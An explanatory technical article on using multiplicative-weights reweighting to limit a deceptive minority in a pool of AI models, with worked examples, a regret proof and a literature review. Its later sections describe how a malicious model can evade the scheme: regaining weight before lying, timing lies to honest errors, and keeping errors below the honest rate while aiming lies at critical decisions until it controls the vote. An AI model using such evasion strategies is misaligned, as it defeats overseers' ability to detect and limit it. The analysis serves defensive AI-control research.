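# Multiplicative weights over untrusted AI models: how far reweighting limits a deceptive minority

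## Many models, one decision, and a weight for each

Multiplicative weights is a family of rules for combining advice from many sources when nobody knows beforehand which ones to trust. Each source has influence in proportion to a number called its weight. After every decision, the rule multiplies the weight of each source that advised badly by a factor below one, so bad advisers lose influence over time. The rules come from online learning, a branch of machine learning about making a series of decisions with feedback after each one. The sources there are usually forecasters or small algorithms, but the same mathematics applies if they are AI models, even if some of them do damage on purpose.

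Suppose an operator has many AI models that can all do the same job, such as reviewing software before it goes live. The operator suspects that a minority are deceptive, meaning they sometimes do harm on purpose and otherwise act to keep their influence. Nobody knows which models these are, and testing beforehand can't reliably identify them, because a deceptive model can behave well in the test.

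*The Case for Mixed Deployment*, an essay that proposes running several different models side by side, gives one reason to want a mixed pool anyway: models from different labs probably fail in less correlated ways than models from the same lab. A related essay, *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment*, lists clues to which models would go bad together, such as overlapping training data or similar internals. Those clues sort models into families but don't show which families are bad.

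So the operator has to judge the models by what they do, and in the meantime has to combine their answers. A poor method of combining them can do worse than picking a model at random. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) reports a test with two maliciously trained models in a pool of eight. One of the methods tested, prompt routing, picks a single model for each query, and it sent 82–93% of queries to a malicious model. Random selection would have sent 25%.

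The pool is the set of N models, which the theory calls experts, whose answers the operator combines. A round is one decision, on which every model gives an answer, and T is the number of rounds. A loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad an answer was, as far as the feedback shows. A model's weight is a positive number, and its weight share is that number divided by the total weight of the pool. The learning rate, written η (eta), sets how sharply weights fall after a loss.

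### The update, by hand

The standard form of the rule is Hedge. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives "exponential weights" and "weighted majority" as other names for it. Every model starts with weight 1, and each round then has four steps:

1. Every model in the pool answers.
2. The operator computes the weight shares and combines the answers according to them.
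3. Feedback gives every model a loss, including the models whose answers had no effect on the decision.
4. The operator multiplies each model's weight by e^(−ηx), where x is that model's loss.

Because the exponents add, a model's weight after any number of rounds is e^(−η × its total loss), whatever order the losses came in.

In this example, η = 1 and five models, A to E, advise a company on software updates. In each round, a model can recommend installing an update today on none, half or all of the company's computers. These answers count as 0, 0.5 and 1, and a model's loss is the distance between its answer and the one that turns out to be right. In round two, the update is faulty and would disable any computer that receives it. E detects the fault but recommends installing the update on every computer.

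| Model | Round 1 (right: all) | Round 2 (right: none) | Round 3 (right: all) | Total loss | Final weight | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all, loss 0 | none, loss 0 | all, loss 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 41.2% |
| B | all, loss 0 | half, loss 0.5 | all, loss 0 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 25.0% |
| C | half, loss 0.5 | none, loss 0 | half, loss 0.5 | 1 | 0.368 | 15.2% |
| D | none, loss 1 | half, loss 0.5 | none, loss 1 | 2.5 | 0.082 | 3.4% |
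| E | all, loss 0 | all, loss 1 | all, loss 0 | 1 | 0.368 | 15.2% |

After round one, A, B and E still have weight 1, while C has e^(−0.5) = 0.607 and D has e^(−1) = 0.368. The total is 3.974, so E enters round two with a share of 25.2%, up from 20% at the start. E lies in round two, and its weight drops to 0.368 and its share to 13.1%. In round three, E answers correctly and keeps its weight, but C and D err, so the total shrinks and E's share rises to 15.2%.

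C is honest but was half wrong twice, and it ends with the same weight as E. D is honest but very inaccurate, and it ends far below both. The weights depend only on total loss, so they carry no information about motive. A lazy model that always answers "all" would also have produced E's record (all, all, all).

### Three ways to get an action out of the weights

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) analyses three ways to turn the models' weight shares into one action. A random pick follows a single model, drawn with probability equal to its weight share. A weighted vote adds up the weight behind each answer and chooses the answer with the most. A weighted average multiplies each model's answer by its share and sums the results, which works only if the answers can be averaged.

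With the round-two weights, the weighted vote, the weighted average and the random pick give different outcomes. A and C recommend "none" with a combined weight of 1.607, B and D recommend "half" with 1.368, and E alone recommends "all" with 1. The weighted vote therefore installs the update on no computers, and the lie does no harm. The weighted average is 0.42, so 42% of the computers get the faulty update, which no model recommended. The random pick installs it on no computers with probability 40%, on half with probability 34%, and on all with probability 25%. On average, the random pick also puts the faulty update on 42% of the computers. But a company might be able to keep operating with 58% of its computers and unable to work at all with none, in which case a one-in-four chance of losing them all is much worse than losing 42% for certain.

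The vote looks best here, partly by luck. If B had honestly misread the update badly enough to say "all" too, its mistake and the lie would have had a combined weight of 2 against 1.607, and the vote would have sent the faulty update to every machine. For yes-or-no questions, the theory favours the random pick. Littlestone and Warmuth show that its expected long-run error rate can come arbitrarily close to the best member's, while the limit they prove for the deterministic vote is twice as high.

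Free text can't be averaged directly, so in one of their set-ups in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They take a weighted average of those lists and return the original answer whose list is closest to it.

### What can be wrong with a model

D is merely inaccurate. Its errors are unintentional and don't depend on its weight, and Hedge reduces its influence as fast as those errors show up in the feedback.

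E is an opportunist, a model that lies whenever it benefits from lying. Each lie reduces its influence, so it has to balance the damage it can do now against the damage it could do later with its weight intact. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System With a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2021) studies this case with two experts and a multiplicative update. One expert is honest and right with a fixed probability. The other knows the true outcome in advance and chooses its answers to maximise the system's total loss. The usual theorems don't require honest experts, though the paper's remark that the theory assumes them is a fair description of what the theorists had in mind. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1995), which introduced Hedge, requires only that losses lie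 between 0 and 1, and allows an adversary to choose them after seeing the weights.

A sleeper behaves well until a chosen moment or trigger. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence against sleepers in teams of language models, describes them as gradually accumulating trust during routine work. Under Hedge no weight ever rises, so a sleeper gains trust indirectly, by making no mistakes and keeping its weight at 1 while the other weights fall. In the table, model A has made no mistakes and holds 41.2% of the influence after three rounds. It may be an excellent honest model or a sleeper, and its record would be the same either way.

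All of this assumes that each weight stays attached to the same model. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) tests panels of three language models in which the adversary takes a new random seat on every task, and finds that this rotation defeats attempts to identify the adversary seat by seat. An operator faces a milder version of the same problem when a supplier swaps the model behind a name without saying so, because the old record belongs to the previous model.

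### Measured loss and real harm

The rule adjusts weights according to losses, but the operator cares about harm. In round one, D received a loss of 1 for advising against a good update, which would have delayed the company by a day. In round two, E's advice would have knocked out every computer, but E received the same loss because the scale stops at 1. The operator could stretch the scale so that 1 stands for the worst conceivable disaster, but then ordinary mistakes would get losses close to zero and the weights would hardly move.

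Some theory does not require a ceiling on losses. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Shibukawa and Ito, 2026) allows rare, extremely large losses as long as a certain average of their size (a moment of order slightly above one, up to two) stays bounded. The learner still observes every loss after each round.

The feedback can also miss harm entirely. If E had recommended an update that worked perfectly until somebody used its hidden back door, E's loss that day would have been 0. Its weight would have stayed the same, and its share of the total weight would have grown with every mistake the others made.

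### Where the rule comes from

The Halving Algorithm, a cruder predecessor of Hedge, follows the majority of the members that have never been wrong and permanently drops a member at its first error. If the pool contains a perfect member, the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or six for 100 models. Otherwise, it eventually drops every member. Littlestone and Warmuth, who published early versions of their work in 1989, instead multiplied a member's weight by a fixed factor after each error, so that no single error can remove a member.

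Their basic version cuts weights only in rounds where the vote comes out wrong, so a model that lies loses no weight if the vote is still right. They prove the same bounds for a version that cuts weights in every round, which an operator looking for liars would want.

Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) gave a general construction that includes the weighted majority and Bayes' rule as special cases. Freund and Schapire extended the weighted majority to any set of options with losses between 0 and 1. They illustrated it with a gambler on horse races who divides each stake among several friends according to how well they have been doing. They also let the operator start with unequal weights that favor the options that seem likely to do well. Their results bound the regret, which is the total loss of the combined system minus the total loss of a benchmark such as the best model.

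The update is identical to Bayes' rule if η = 1, each model states a probability for every possible outcome, and its loss is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability p that it gave to what actually happened. The update then multiplies the model's weight by e^(ln p) = p, just as Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by p. A model that gave 0.8 to the actual outcome gains weight fourfold relative to one that gave 0.2. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) notes that the weights in this case are Bayesian posterior probabilities. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) present exponential weights as an extension of the Bayesian mixture from log loss to arbitrary losses.

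E's final share of 15.2% is not the probability that E is honest. The Bayesian reading requires log loss, and the losses in the table are distances. Even with log loss, the posterior would reflect only how well each model's forecasts fit the outcomes, and a patient liar can achieve a good fit too.

### A hundred models and ten thousand rounds

A larger example has 100 models instead of five, and the pool makes 10,000 decisions. Ten of the models are deceptive. The other 90 are honest, meaning they try to do the task well but make mistakes. All 100 start with equal weight, so honest models hold 0.9 of the starting weight, a fraction called the honest share h. If all ten deceptive models lied on every decision and the operator never changed the weights, an operator who picked a model at random each time would follow a lie about 1,000 times.

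Over a run of that length, η = 1 is far too high, since a few unlucky errors would leave a good model with almost no weight. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) derives a value that equals √(8 ln N / T) when feedback follows every round, or about 0.06 here. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* uses half that. At η = 0.06, an outright lie with a loss of 1 reduces a model's weight by about 6%. A deceptive model must incur about a dozen more such losses than an honest one before its weight falls to half the honest model's.

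No experiment published up to early December 2026 appears to have run Hedge over a pool of frontier models (the most capable ones) that includes a deceptive minority. Separate studies have tested parts of this scheme. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) uses Hedge to choose which small language model should draft text for a larger one, and finds that it beats methods that learn only from the option they followed, but none of its drafters is deceptive. Stan and Napoletano include adversaries, but they fit the weights once, on about 25 labelled questions, and leave updating during use as an open problem. In *Among Us* (2026), Yang, Ding and colleagues added one malicious model to five others and had a supervisor switch off suspected models, but they did not reweight the models from round to round.

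Ebrahimi and colleagues come closest. After each question they multiply every model's credibility score by 1 + η × contribution × reward. The reward is for the team's joint answer, and in most of their set-ups an AI judge estimates each model's contribution, so a model's score can change for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its own answer. Their main experiments use five small models, of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and prompt three of them, a majority, to lie. They warn that models fine-tuned to deceive might evade the scores.

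## How much total harm the weights allow

Unlike those experiments, a half-page proof for Hedge gives an upper bound on the damage a deceptive minority can do over a long run. The bound holds whatever the deceptive models answer and whenever they defect, even if they can see the weights.

The ceiling applies to the system's loss, which in each round is the average of the models' losses, weighted by their shares. If the system picks a model at random according to these shares, this is its expected loss just before the draw. If it takes a weighted average of the answers, its loss is no higher than this as long as the loss is a distance, as in the software example. If it takes a weighted vote, its loss can be up to about twice as high.

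### Following the total weight

The proof tracks W, the total weight of the pool. Only each model's share of the total matters, so let the starting weights add up to 1, with the honest models holding h. Freund and Schapire, who adapted the argument from Littlestone and Warmuth, bound the final W from above using the system's losses and from below using the losses of a group of good models.

Take a single round first. Write pᵢ for model i's share, xᵢ for its loss and ℓ for the system's loss, the sum of all the pᵢxᵢ. Each weight shrinks by its own factor, so the total shrinks by the average of those factors, weighted by share:

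(1) W after ÷ W before = Σ pᵢ e^(−ηxᵢ)

If models with a lot of influence do badly, the pool loses a lot of weight. The next line turns this into an inequality:

(2) Σ pᵢ e^(−ηxᵢ) ≤ e^(−ηℓ + η²/8)

This is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard fact about averages of exponentials. If every model had the same loss ℓ, the total weight would shrink by a factor of exactly e^(−ηℓ). When the losses differ, it shrinks by less, and the η²/8 in the exponent bounds the difference. That difference is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the losses, and numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. In round one of the software example, where η = 1, the average loss was 0.3 and the total weight fell from 5 to 3.974. This is a factor of 0.795, which is between e^(−0.3) = 0.741 and e^(−0.3 + 0.125) = 0.839.

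Multiplying the factors for all T rounds gives the upper bound, where L is the system's total loss:

(3) final W ≤ e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

For the lower bound, throw away whatever weight the deceptive models still have. It can't be negative, so the honest models' weight alone is no more than the total. Write wᵢ for an honest model's starting weight and Lᵢ for its total loss:

(4) final W ≥ Σ wᵢ e^(−ηLᵢ), summed over the honest models

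Now let A be the average total loss of the honest models. The curve e^(−x) bends upward, so honest models with less loss than average gain more weight than those with more loss give up (Jensen's inequality). Treating all of them as average can therefore only lower the sum:

(5) final W ≥ h e^(−ηA)

The lower bound can't exceed the upper one. Taking logarithms of (3) and (5) and dividing by η gives the result:

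(6) L ≤ A + ln(1/h)/η + ηT/8

The system loses at most what the average honest model loses, plus two terms. The first, ln(1/h)/η, accounts for the loss incurred while shifting influence away from the deceptive models, and it falls as η rises. The second, ηT/8, accounts for the loss from reacting to noise, such as an honest model's unlucky streak, and it grows with η. The formula doesn't depend on how the deceptive models behave, because step (4) discarded them.

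Freund and Schapire's published version compares the system with the worst model in the chosen group. In *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*, Koolen and van Erven (2015) use the same averaging step as line (5) for a different algorithm and compare it with the group's average.

### The running example in numbers

The sum of the two extra terms is smallest when they are equal, which happens at η = √(8 ln(1/h)/T). The sum is then √(T ln(1/h)/2). With 90 honest models out of 100 and 10,000 rounds, ln(1/h) is 0.105, η is 0.0092, and each term is about 11.5, so the total excess is at most about 23.

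Suppose the average honest model errs on 5% of decisions, or 500 times. The system's expected number of errors is then at most 523, and honest models' mistakes make up by far the largest part of these. With equal weights throughout and ten models lying on every decision, the expected number would be 1,450. Because the system picks a model at random, the actual count at this error rate would typically land within about 22 of its expected value, so an operator could hardly detect the excess of 23 in a single run.

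The 23 is small even though the weights react slowly. At η = 0.0092, a lie with a loss of 1 lowers a model's weight by less than 1%, and a deceptive model's weight falls to half an honest model's only after it has had about 75 more such losses than the honest model. If the ten models lied on every decision and the others never erred, a random pick would follow about 11.5 lies in expectation, which equals the first extra term. A higher rate would lower the weights of such constant liars faster, but it would also make the weights react more strongly to noise, and a model that adapts to a fixed rate can make its lies less conspicuous.

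The usual bound for Hedge compares the system with the best of N models. That model starts with a weight of 1/N, so ln N replaces ln(1/h), and the excess is at most √(T ln N/2), or about 152 in this example. But the 152 and the 23 are excesses over different benchmarks, so the smaller excess doesn't always mean a lower total.

Suppose the average honest model makes 500 mistakes and the best model makes 200. At η = 0.06, the rate tuned for the best model, the system's expected total is at most 352 by the usual bound and 578 by the honest-share bound. Both bounds hold, so the ceiling is the lower one, 352. At η = 0.0092 the bounds are 713 and 523, so the ceiling is 523. The higher rate is better if the operator expects the honest models to differ a lot in skill. If they are about equally good, the higher rate mostly adds noise.

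### Why the size of the pool drops out

The formula depends on the honest share but not on the number of models. With 1,000 models, 100 of them deceptive, the excess over the average honest model is still at most 23, while the bound against the single best model rises from 152 to 186. With a million models, the bound against the best model is 263.

The ln N term comes from having to find the good model. One good model among N begins with almost no influence, and the others have to lose a lot of weight before its advice counts for much. When 90% of the weight is honest from the start, very little searching is needed. Littlestone and Warmuth had already shown a version of this for the weighted vote. If k members of a pool of N make m mistakes in total, the vote makes at most a constant times (log(N/k) + m/k) mistakes. If the good members are a fixed fraction of the pool, N/k is fixed, so the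 log term does not grow with the pool.

An attacker therefore gains from holding a larger share of the pool, but not from the pool simply being larger. If someone enters 80 more copies of the deceptive models in the running example, h falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the ceiling rises from 23 to 59. An operator can prevent this by giving each supplier a fixed starting weight to split among its models, because h measures weight, not the number of models.

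### When honest models rarely or never err

Line (2) adds η²/8 in every round, even when no model errs. Freund and Schapire use a different inequality that adds nothing in such rounds and gives a better bound when losses are small. If the operator knows in advance that the average honest model will lose at most K in total, then for a suitable η the excess is at most √(2K ln(1/h)) + ln(1/h). The last column of the table gives the same bound for a single best model that loses at most K, with η tuned for that case.

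| Loss limit K over 10,000 rounds | η for the honest-share bound | Excess over the average honest model | Excess over the single best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.020 | 10.4 | 72 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 4.7 | 35 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 14 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.105 | 4.6 |

The fewer mistakes honest models make, the more the operator can cut a model's weight for each mistake. In the last row honest models never err, and the best rule is to discard any model at its first error, as the Halving Algorithm does. Each round then removes at least a fraction ℓ of the remaining weight, and the total weight never falls below h. The system's total expected loss is therefore at most ln(1/h), or 0.105, however long the run is.

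The ten deceptive models can get close to this ceiling by lying one at a time. A random pick follows the first liar with probability 1/100, the second with probability 1/99, and so on to 1/91 for the tenth, so the expected number of lies followed is 0.1048. If all ten lie in the same round, the expected number is 0.1. In both cases the chance of never following a lie is exactly 90%, because 99/100 × 98/99 × … × 90/91 = 90/100. Ten thousand rounds under this rule therefore carry no more risk of following a lie than one random pick from the original pool. That risk is still 10%, which matters a great deal if one lie can do irreversible harm.

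A weighted vote does better here. If honest models never err and hold more than half the weight, they outvote the rest and the vote is never wrong. If they are a minority, each wrong vote means that models holding at least half the remaining weight were wrong and are removed. Since the total weight can't fall below h, there can be at most log₂(1/h) wrong votes. With ten honest models in 100, the vote would be wrong at most three times.

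If honest models make mistakes, this rule soon discards them too. Even an honest model that is wrong on one decision in a thousand would almost never survive 10,000 rounds, though a deceptive model that delays its attack might.

### What no method can improve on

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) shows that the smallest achievable excess over the single best expert is √(T ln N/2), up to a factor that approaches 1 as the pool and the run grow. The proof of the lower bound uses experts that answer by flipping coins.

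The same argument applies to the running example. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each model's loss is 0 or 1 in each round. Any way of combining the models then has an expected loss of at least 5,000. The best of the 100 models will finish about 125 below that by luck alone, so no method can guarantee an excess over the best model much smaller than 125. Hedge guarantees at most 152. The luckiest 90 models will finish nearly 10 below 5,000 on average, and the operator can't rule out that those are the honest ones. No method can therefore guarantee an excess over the average honest model much smaller than 10. Hedge guarantees at most 23, which is within a factor of about two and a half of that limit.

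*Minimax Optimal Quantile and Semi-Adversarial Regret via Root-Logarithmic Regularizers* (Negrea, Campolongo and colleagues, 2021) proves the first general lower bound of this kind. The bound is of order √(T ln(1/ε)), for regret relative to the worst model in the best fraction ε of the pool. The theorem covers fractions up to a quarter, so it applies to a small honest minority but not to a pool that is 90% honest.

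These limits apply to rules that may randomize. On yes-or-no questions, no deterministic rule can avoid the weighted vote's factor of two. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the best expert makes at most k mistakes, an adversary can force about 2k mistakes on the best deterministic rule and about k, in expectation, on the best randomized one, plus terms that grow more slowly than k.

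The factor of two comes from mistakes that coincide. Suppose the deceptive models have already lost their weight, and the 90 honest models have equal weight and make 500 mistakes each, or 45,000 in all. The vote is wrong only when at least 45 of them are wrong at once. In the worst case, that can happen 1,000 times, twice the average model's 500. If the mistakes are independent, it practically never happens, and the vote is far better than the random pick. The choice between the vote and the random pick therefore depends on how correlated the honest models' errors are, which the worst-case theory does not account for. Filmus and colleagues also note that rules that follow one expert picked at random are never quite optimal, even if some expert makes no mistakes. In the error-free pool above, which is an extreme case, the vote made no errors, while the random pick had a 10% chance of following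 a lie.

### If nobody knows the honest share

The tuned rate depends on h, which an operator who suspects deception can only guess. A pessimistic guess raises the ceiling only a little. If the operator assumes that half the pool is honest and the true share is 0.9, the ceiling rises from 23 to 34. If the operator assumes 0.9 and the true share is a half, the ceiling is 87 instead of 59.

Many papers try to avoid the guess, mostly by using quantile bounds, which compare the system with the model at a chosen rank in the pool. With 90 honest models out of 100, the natural choice is the 90th best, which does at least as well as the worst honest model. NormalHedge, which Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu introduced in 2009, was the first algorithm designed for this. It gives weight only to models that have done better than the system so far, and the weight rises steeply with their lead. Its bound still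 depended slightly on the size of the pool. Chernov and Vovk removed that dependence in *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* (2010), which helps when many near-copies inflate the pool's size.

Koolen and van Erven's algorithm, Squint, averages over all learning rates between 0 and 1/2 instead of choosing one. For each rate, a model's weight depends on its lead over the system and on V, the sum of the squared differences between the system's loss and the model's. The rates that suit the data come to dominate the average, so nobody has to know h. The bound also shrinks when V is small. In *Achieving All with No Parameters*, Luo and Schapire (2015) reach a similar goal by adapting NormalHedge to each model separately.

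*Comparator-Adaptive Φ-Regret* (2025) gets a near-optimal quantile bound using multiplicative-weights algorithms as building blocks. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (Freund, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) proves that a variant of NormalHedge has a bound that adapts to both the quantile and the variance, which answers a relaxed form of a question Freund posed in 2016. *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm* (Luo, 2026) gets a similar bound from a small change to Squint, and also states the original bound with all its constants.

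With those constants filled in, these methods don't look attractive for the running example. Squint's guaranteed excess over the 90th-best model is about 465 if V is as large as it can be, and about 114 if models err independently on 5% of rounds. Freund and colleagues' bound is above 400 even if V is zero, because it includes a starting constant larger than the number of rounds, 10,000. Negrea and colleagues' method guarantees an excess of at most 493 over the honest average. Plain Hedge guarantees at most 78 over the same average with η = 0.06, a rate that can be set knowing only the number of models and rounds.

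These are guarantees, and the algorithms may do much better in practice. But their advantage is in how the bounds scale when the pool is very large and only a small, unknown fraction of the models are good. An operator who is fairly sure of an honest majority would do better to assume h = 0.5 and run Hedge.

### What the proof assumes

The figure of 23 depends on these premises:

- Every loss lies between 0 and 1. Line (2) fails without a limit on how far losses can differ. Shibukawa and Ito, who replace the limit with a bounded moment, show that the best possible regret then grows faster than √T. If only the moment of order 1.5 is bounded, it grows like T^(2/3), which for 10,000 rounds is 464 instead of 100, before constants.
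- The operator sees the loss of every model after every round, and before the next one begins. Late or missing feedback changes the bound.
- The measured loss equals the harm. The proof limits only the measured loss.
- Harms add up. A hundred losses of 0.01 count the same as one loss of 1, and no single decision can end the run or make later ones worse. An irreversible act breaks this premise.
- The random draw stays secret until all the models have answered. They may know the weights, but a deceptive model that knew the operator was about to follow it could lie only in those rounds.
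- The honest models' losses are taken as they come. If a deceptive model plants confusing code that causes honest reviewers to make 300 more mistakes each, A rises by 300 and so does the ceiling. The excess over the average honest model would still be at most 23.

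## A malicious model that adapts to the weights

The upper bound on total loss holds whatever the deceptive models do, but it doesn't show which behaviour does the most damage or how. Two papers work this out for a pool of one honest expert and one malicious expert who knows every right answer in advance. Etesami and colleagues analysed this setting first. *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) then proved bounds on what the malicious expert can achieve.

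Every decision is a yes-or-no question, which the honest expert gets right with probability μ (mu), independently in each round. The malicious expert also knows μ and the current weights, and decides each time whether to lie. The system answers with the weighted average, so its loss is the combined share of whichever experts were wrong. If p is the malicious expert's share, there are four cases:

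| | Honest expert right | Honest expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious expert lies | loss p, then p falls | loss 1, p stays the same |
| Malicious expert tells the truth | loss 0, p stays the same | loss 1 − p, then p rises |

The numbers below use μ = 0.9, equal starting weights and a penalty that halves a weight (η = 0.69). The honest expert alone would have an average loss of 1 − μ = 0.10.

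### Plans fixed in advance

Etesami and colleagues prove that if the malicious expert must choose its whole sequence of lies and truths before the first round, lying every time is close to the best plan, and the average loss approaches 1 − μ as the run gets longer. The constant liar's share of the weight falls each time the honest expert is right, from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. These shares add up to about 1.26, which is the total extra loss the liar causes.

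More complex fixed plans gain very little, because they can't respond to the honest expert's errors. If the plan lies in more than 10% of rounds, the malicious share falls towards zero and only the honest expert's errors matter. If it lies less often, the share rises towards one and the system's error rate becomes the plan's lie rate, which is below 10%. At exactly 10%, the share has no steady trend, but it spends nearly all of a long run close to zero or one, and the average loss is 0.10 near either value.

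Etesami and colleagues conclude that the rule is not very robust, because a naive liar does almost as much damage as any fixed plan could. But nearly all of that damage comes from the honest expert's own errors.

### Plans that watch the weights

A malicious expert that reacts to its current share can do more damage. Bayraktar and colleagues analyse a two-state plan in which the malicious expert lies when its share is 1/2. If the honest expert was right in that round, the malicious expert's share drops to 1/3. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which lifts its share back to 1/2. This plan raises the average loss from 0.10 to 0.115.

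The extra 0.015 comes from timing. A lie that the honest expert doesn't repeat adds 1/2 to the loss, because the malicious expert holds half the weight when it lies. The lie raises the honest expert's share to 2/3, so the honest expert's next mistake adds 2/3. Together the two errors add 7/6, whereas they would have added 1 if the shares had stayed fixed. There are 0.09 such pairs per round on average, and 0.09 × 1/6 = 0.015. Regaining weight before lying again helps the malicious expert because its next lie then adds 1/2 instead of 1/3. To regain that weight, it only has to tell the truth and wait for the honest expert to err.

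For any accuracy μ and any fixed penalty, the two-state plan's average loss is 1 − μ + μ(1 − μ) × d, where d is the drop in share after a lie. With the numbers used here, no plan causes a higher average loss in the long run. An honest mistake has to undo each drop in the malicious share, or the share runs out, and no single error moves the share by more than 1/6. The two-state plan lies in exactly 10% of rounds, as often as the honest expert errs. Lying more often would run down the malicious share, while lying less often would leave some honest mistakes that could have offset more lies.

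Bayraktar and colleagues prove that the average loss is at most 1 − μ², or 0.19, for every fixed penalty. The formula gives this value when d = 1, which would mean that one error moves all the influence from one expert to the other. If the experts start with equal weights, d is at most 1/2, because the malicious expert's share must land on 1/2 as it moves between the extremes, however harsh the penalty. The average loss is then at most 0.145.

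Etesami and colleagues show how to compute the best reacting plan for a run of any length by working backwards from the last round. In their simulations, the gap between this plan and the fixed ones widens as the run gets longer. They also simulated one malicious expert against four honest ones. When the honest experts were equally accurate, the loss was very close to that of a two-expert model in which one honest expert held the combined weight of all four. When their accuracies ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, the two losses were further apart.

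Both papers fix the operator's rule and optimise only the attack. *Prediction against a limited adversary* (2020) studies a related game in which the forecaster also plays strategically and the adversary chooses one expert to control in each round.

*Beating the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Aggarwal, Castellanos Joo and Gupta, 2017) simulates attackers who rebuild weight in larger pools. The attacker controls a tenth of the experts, and the honest ones answer by flipping coins. After seeing the honest answers, the attacker tries to make the weighted vote wrong while having experts with as much of its weight as possible answer correctly, so that their weight grows. With 1,000 experts, the attacker's total weight rises for about 11 rounds before it starts to fall. The number of rounds until the vote is first right grows roughly in proportion to the size of the pool. Without an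 attacker, the first correct vote takes fewer than two rounds on average.

A second, adaptive attacker chooses which experts to take over during the run and can also flip the answers of a few honest experts in each round. Its moves take so much computation that Aggarwal and colleagues could test it only in small pools, where the delay rose sharply beyond 13 experts. The honest experts in these tests answered at random and so did little to counter the attacker. The delays would probably be much shorter in a pool of usually accurate models.

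The timing attack depends on each error carrying a large penalty. At a low learning rate η, a single error changes a share of the weight by at most about η/4, or 0.0023 at the running example's tuned rate of η = 0.0092. With an honest error rate of 5%, good timing then adds about one error over 10,000 rounds, compared with about 11.5 from ten constant liars.

### Letting the learning rate shrink

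Even a small gain per round adds up if the run never ends and the learning rate stays fixed. Bayraktar and colleagues therefore propose a rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the round number. The average loss then returns to 1 − μ. No rule that starts from equal weights can do better against every attack in this model, because when the malicious expert always lies, the system has no source more accurate than the honest expert.

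The proof needs only a general regret bound. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) states one for N experts and a learning rate of η_t = 2√(ln N / t). After any number of rounds T, the algorithm's total loss exceeds the best expert's, and so the honest expert's, by at most √(T ln N). With two experts, this bound is 83 after 10,000 rounds and 833 after a million, so the average loss is at most 0.1083 and 0.1008 respectively.

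An operator who knows the length of the run can use a fixed rate. One chosen for 10,000 rounds limits the excess to 59. A shrinking rate suits a service with no planned end. Mourtada and Gaïffas also show that if one expert is better than all the others by a steady margin, the excess stops growing under a shrinking rate but can still grow like √T under a fixed rate tuned to the length of the run.

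The two ways to apply a shrinking rate give very different protection. The whole-record form recomputes each weight as e^(−η_t × total loss), so the current rate applies to every past error. The newest-loss form keeps the old weights and applies the current rate only to the latest loss. The two are identical if the rate is constant, but if it shrinks, the newest-loss form punishes early errors much more than late ones. Fang, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging*, describe an earlier proof by Orabona and Pál that the newest-loss form's regret can grow in proportion to T. They fix the method by mixing a little of the starting weights back in at each step. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, find that the newest-loss form is also worse when somebody tampers with the feedback.

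Bayraktar and colleagues write their remedy in the newest-loss form, although the theorem they rely on covers the whole-record form. Their result doesn't hold for the rule as written. Suppose the malicious expert tells the truth for 8,100 rounds and then lies for 1,900:

- In the newest-loss form, the lead it built up early, when the rate was high, outlasts nearly all of the lies. The total loss comes to more than 1,800.
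- In the whole-record form, the honest expert has about 810 errors by round 8,100. After about 900 lies the malicious expert's record is just as bad, and its influence collapses. The total loss ends up near 1,000, which is what the honest expert alone would have produced.

The whole-record form also has a drawback. As the rate falls, old errors count for less, so a model that lied early can regain influence. In a pool of 100, a model with 50 more errors than the honest models by round 1,000 has about 0.1% of an honest model's weight. If it errs exactly as often as they do from then on, its weight rises to about 12% of an honest model's by round 10,000. The regret bound already allows for this, but an operator can't assume that a low weight will stay low.

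### Lies within the honest error rate

No learning rate helps against a malicious model that errs no more often than the honest ones. Its weight doesn't fall relative to theirs, and it can choose which errors to make.

In the running example, honest models err on 5% of decisions, or 500 times each. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 decisions are critical and spread evenly over the run, and an error on one adds the same loss as any other error. An honest model gets about five of them wrong. Each of the ten deceptive models also makes 500 errors, but gets all 100 critical decisions wrong. The weights stay roughly equal, and picking a model at random gives 500 errors in expectation, the same as the average honest model. The regret is zero, but the expected number of critical errors rises from 5 to 14.5.

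The deceptive models can do more damage by making fewer errors than the honest ones. Suppose they lie on the 100 critical decisions and are right on everything else. Each then makes 400 fewer errors than an honest model, and at η = 0.0092 its weight ends up about 39 times as large. The system's expected total falls from 500 errors to about 328, so the operator sees a clear improvement, but the expected number of critical errors rises to about 46. If honest errors rarely coincide, a weighted vote would prevent the lies from deciding the outcome at first. After about 6,000 rounds, however, the ten deceptive models would hold more than half the weight, and their lies would decide all of the roughly 40 remaining critical decisions.

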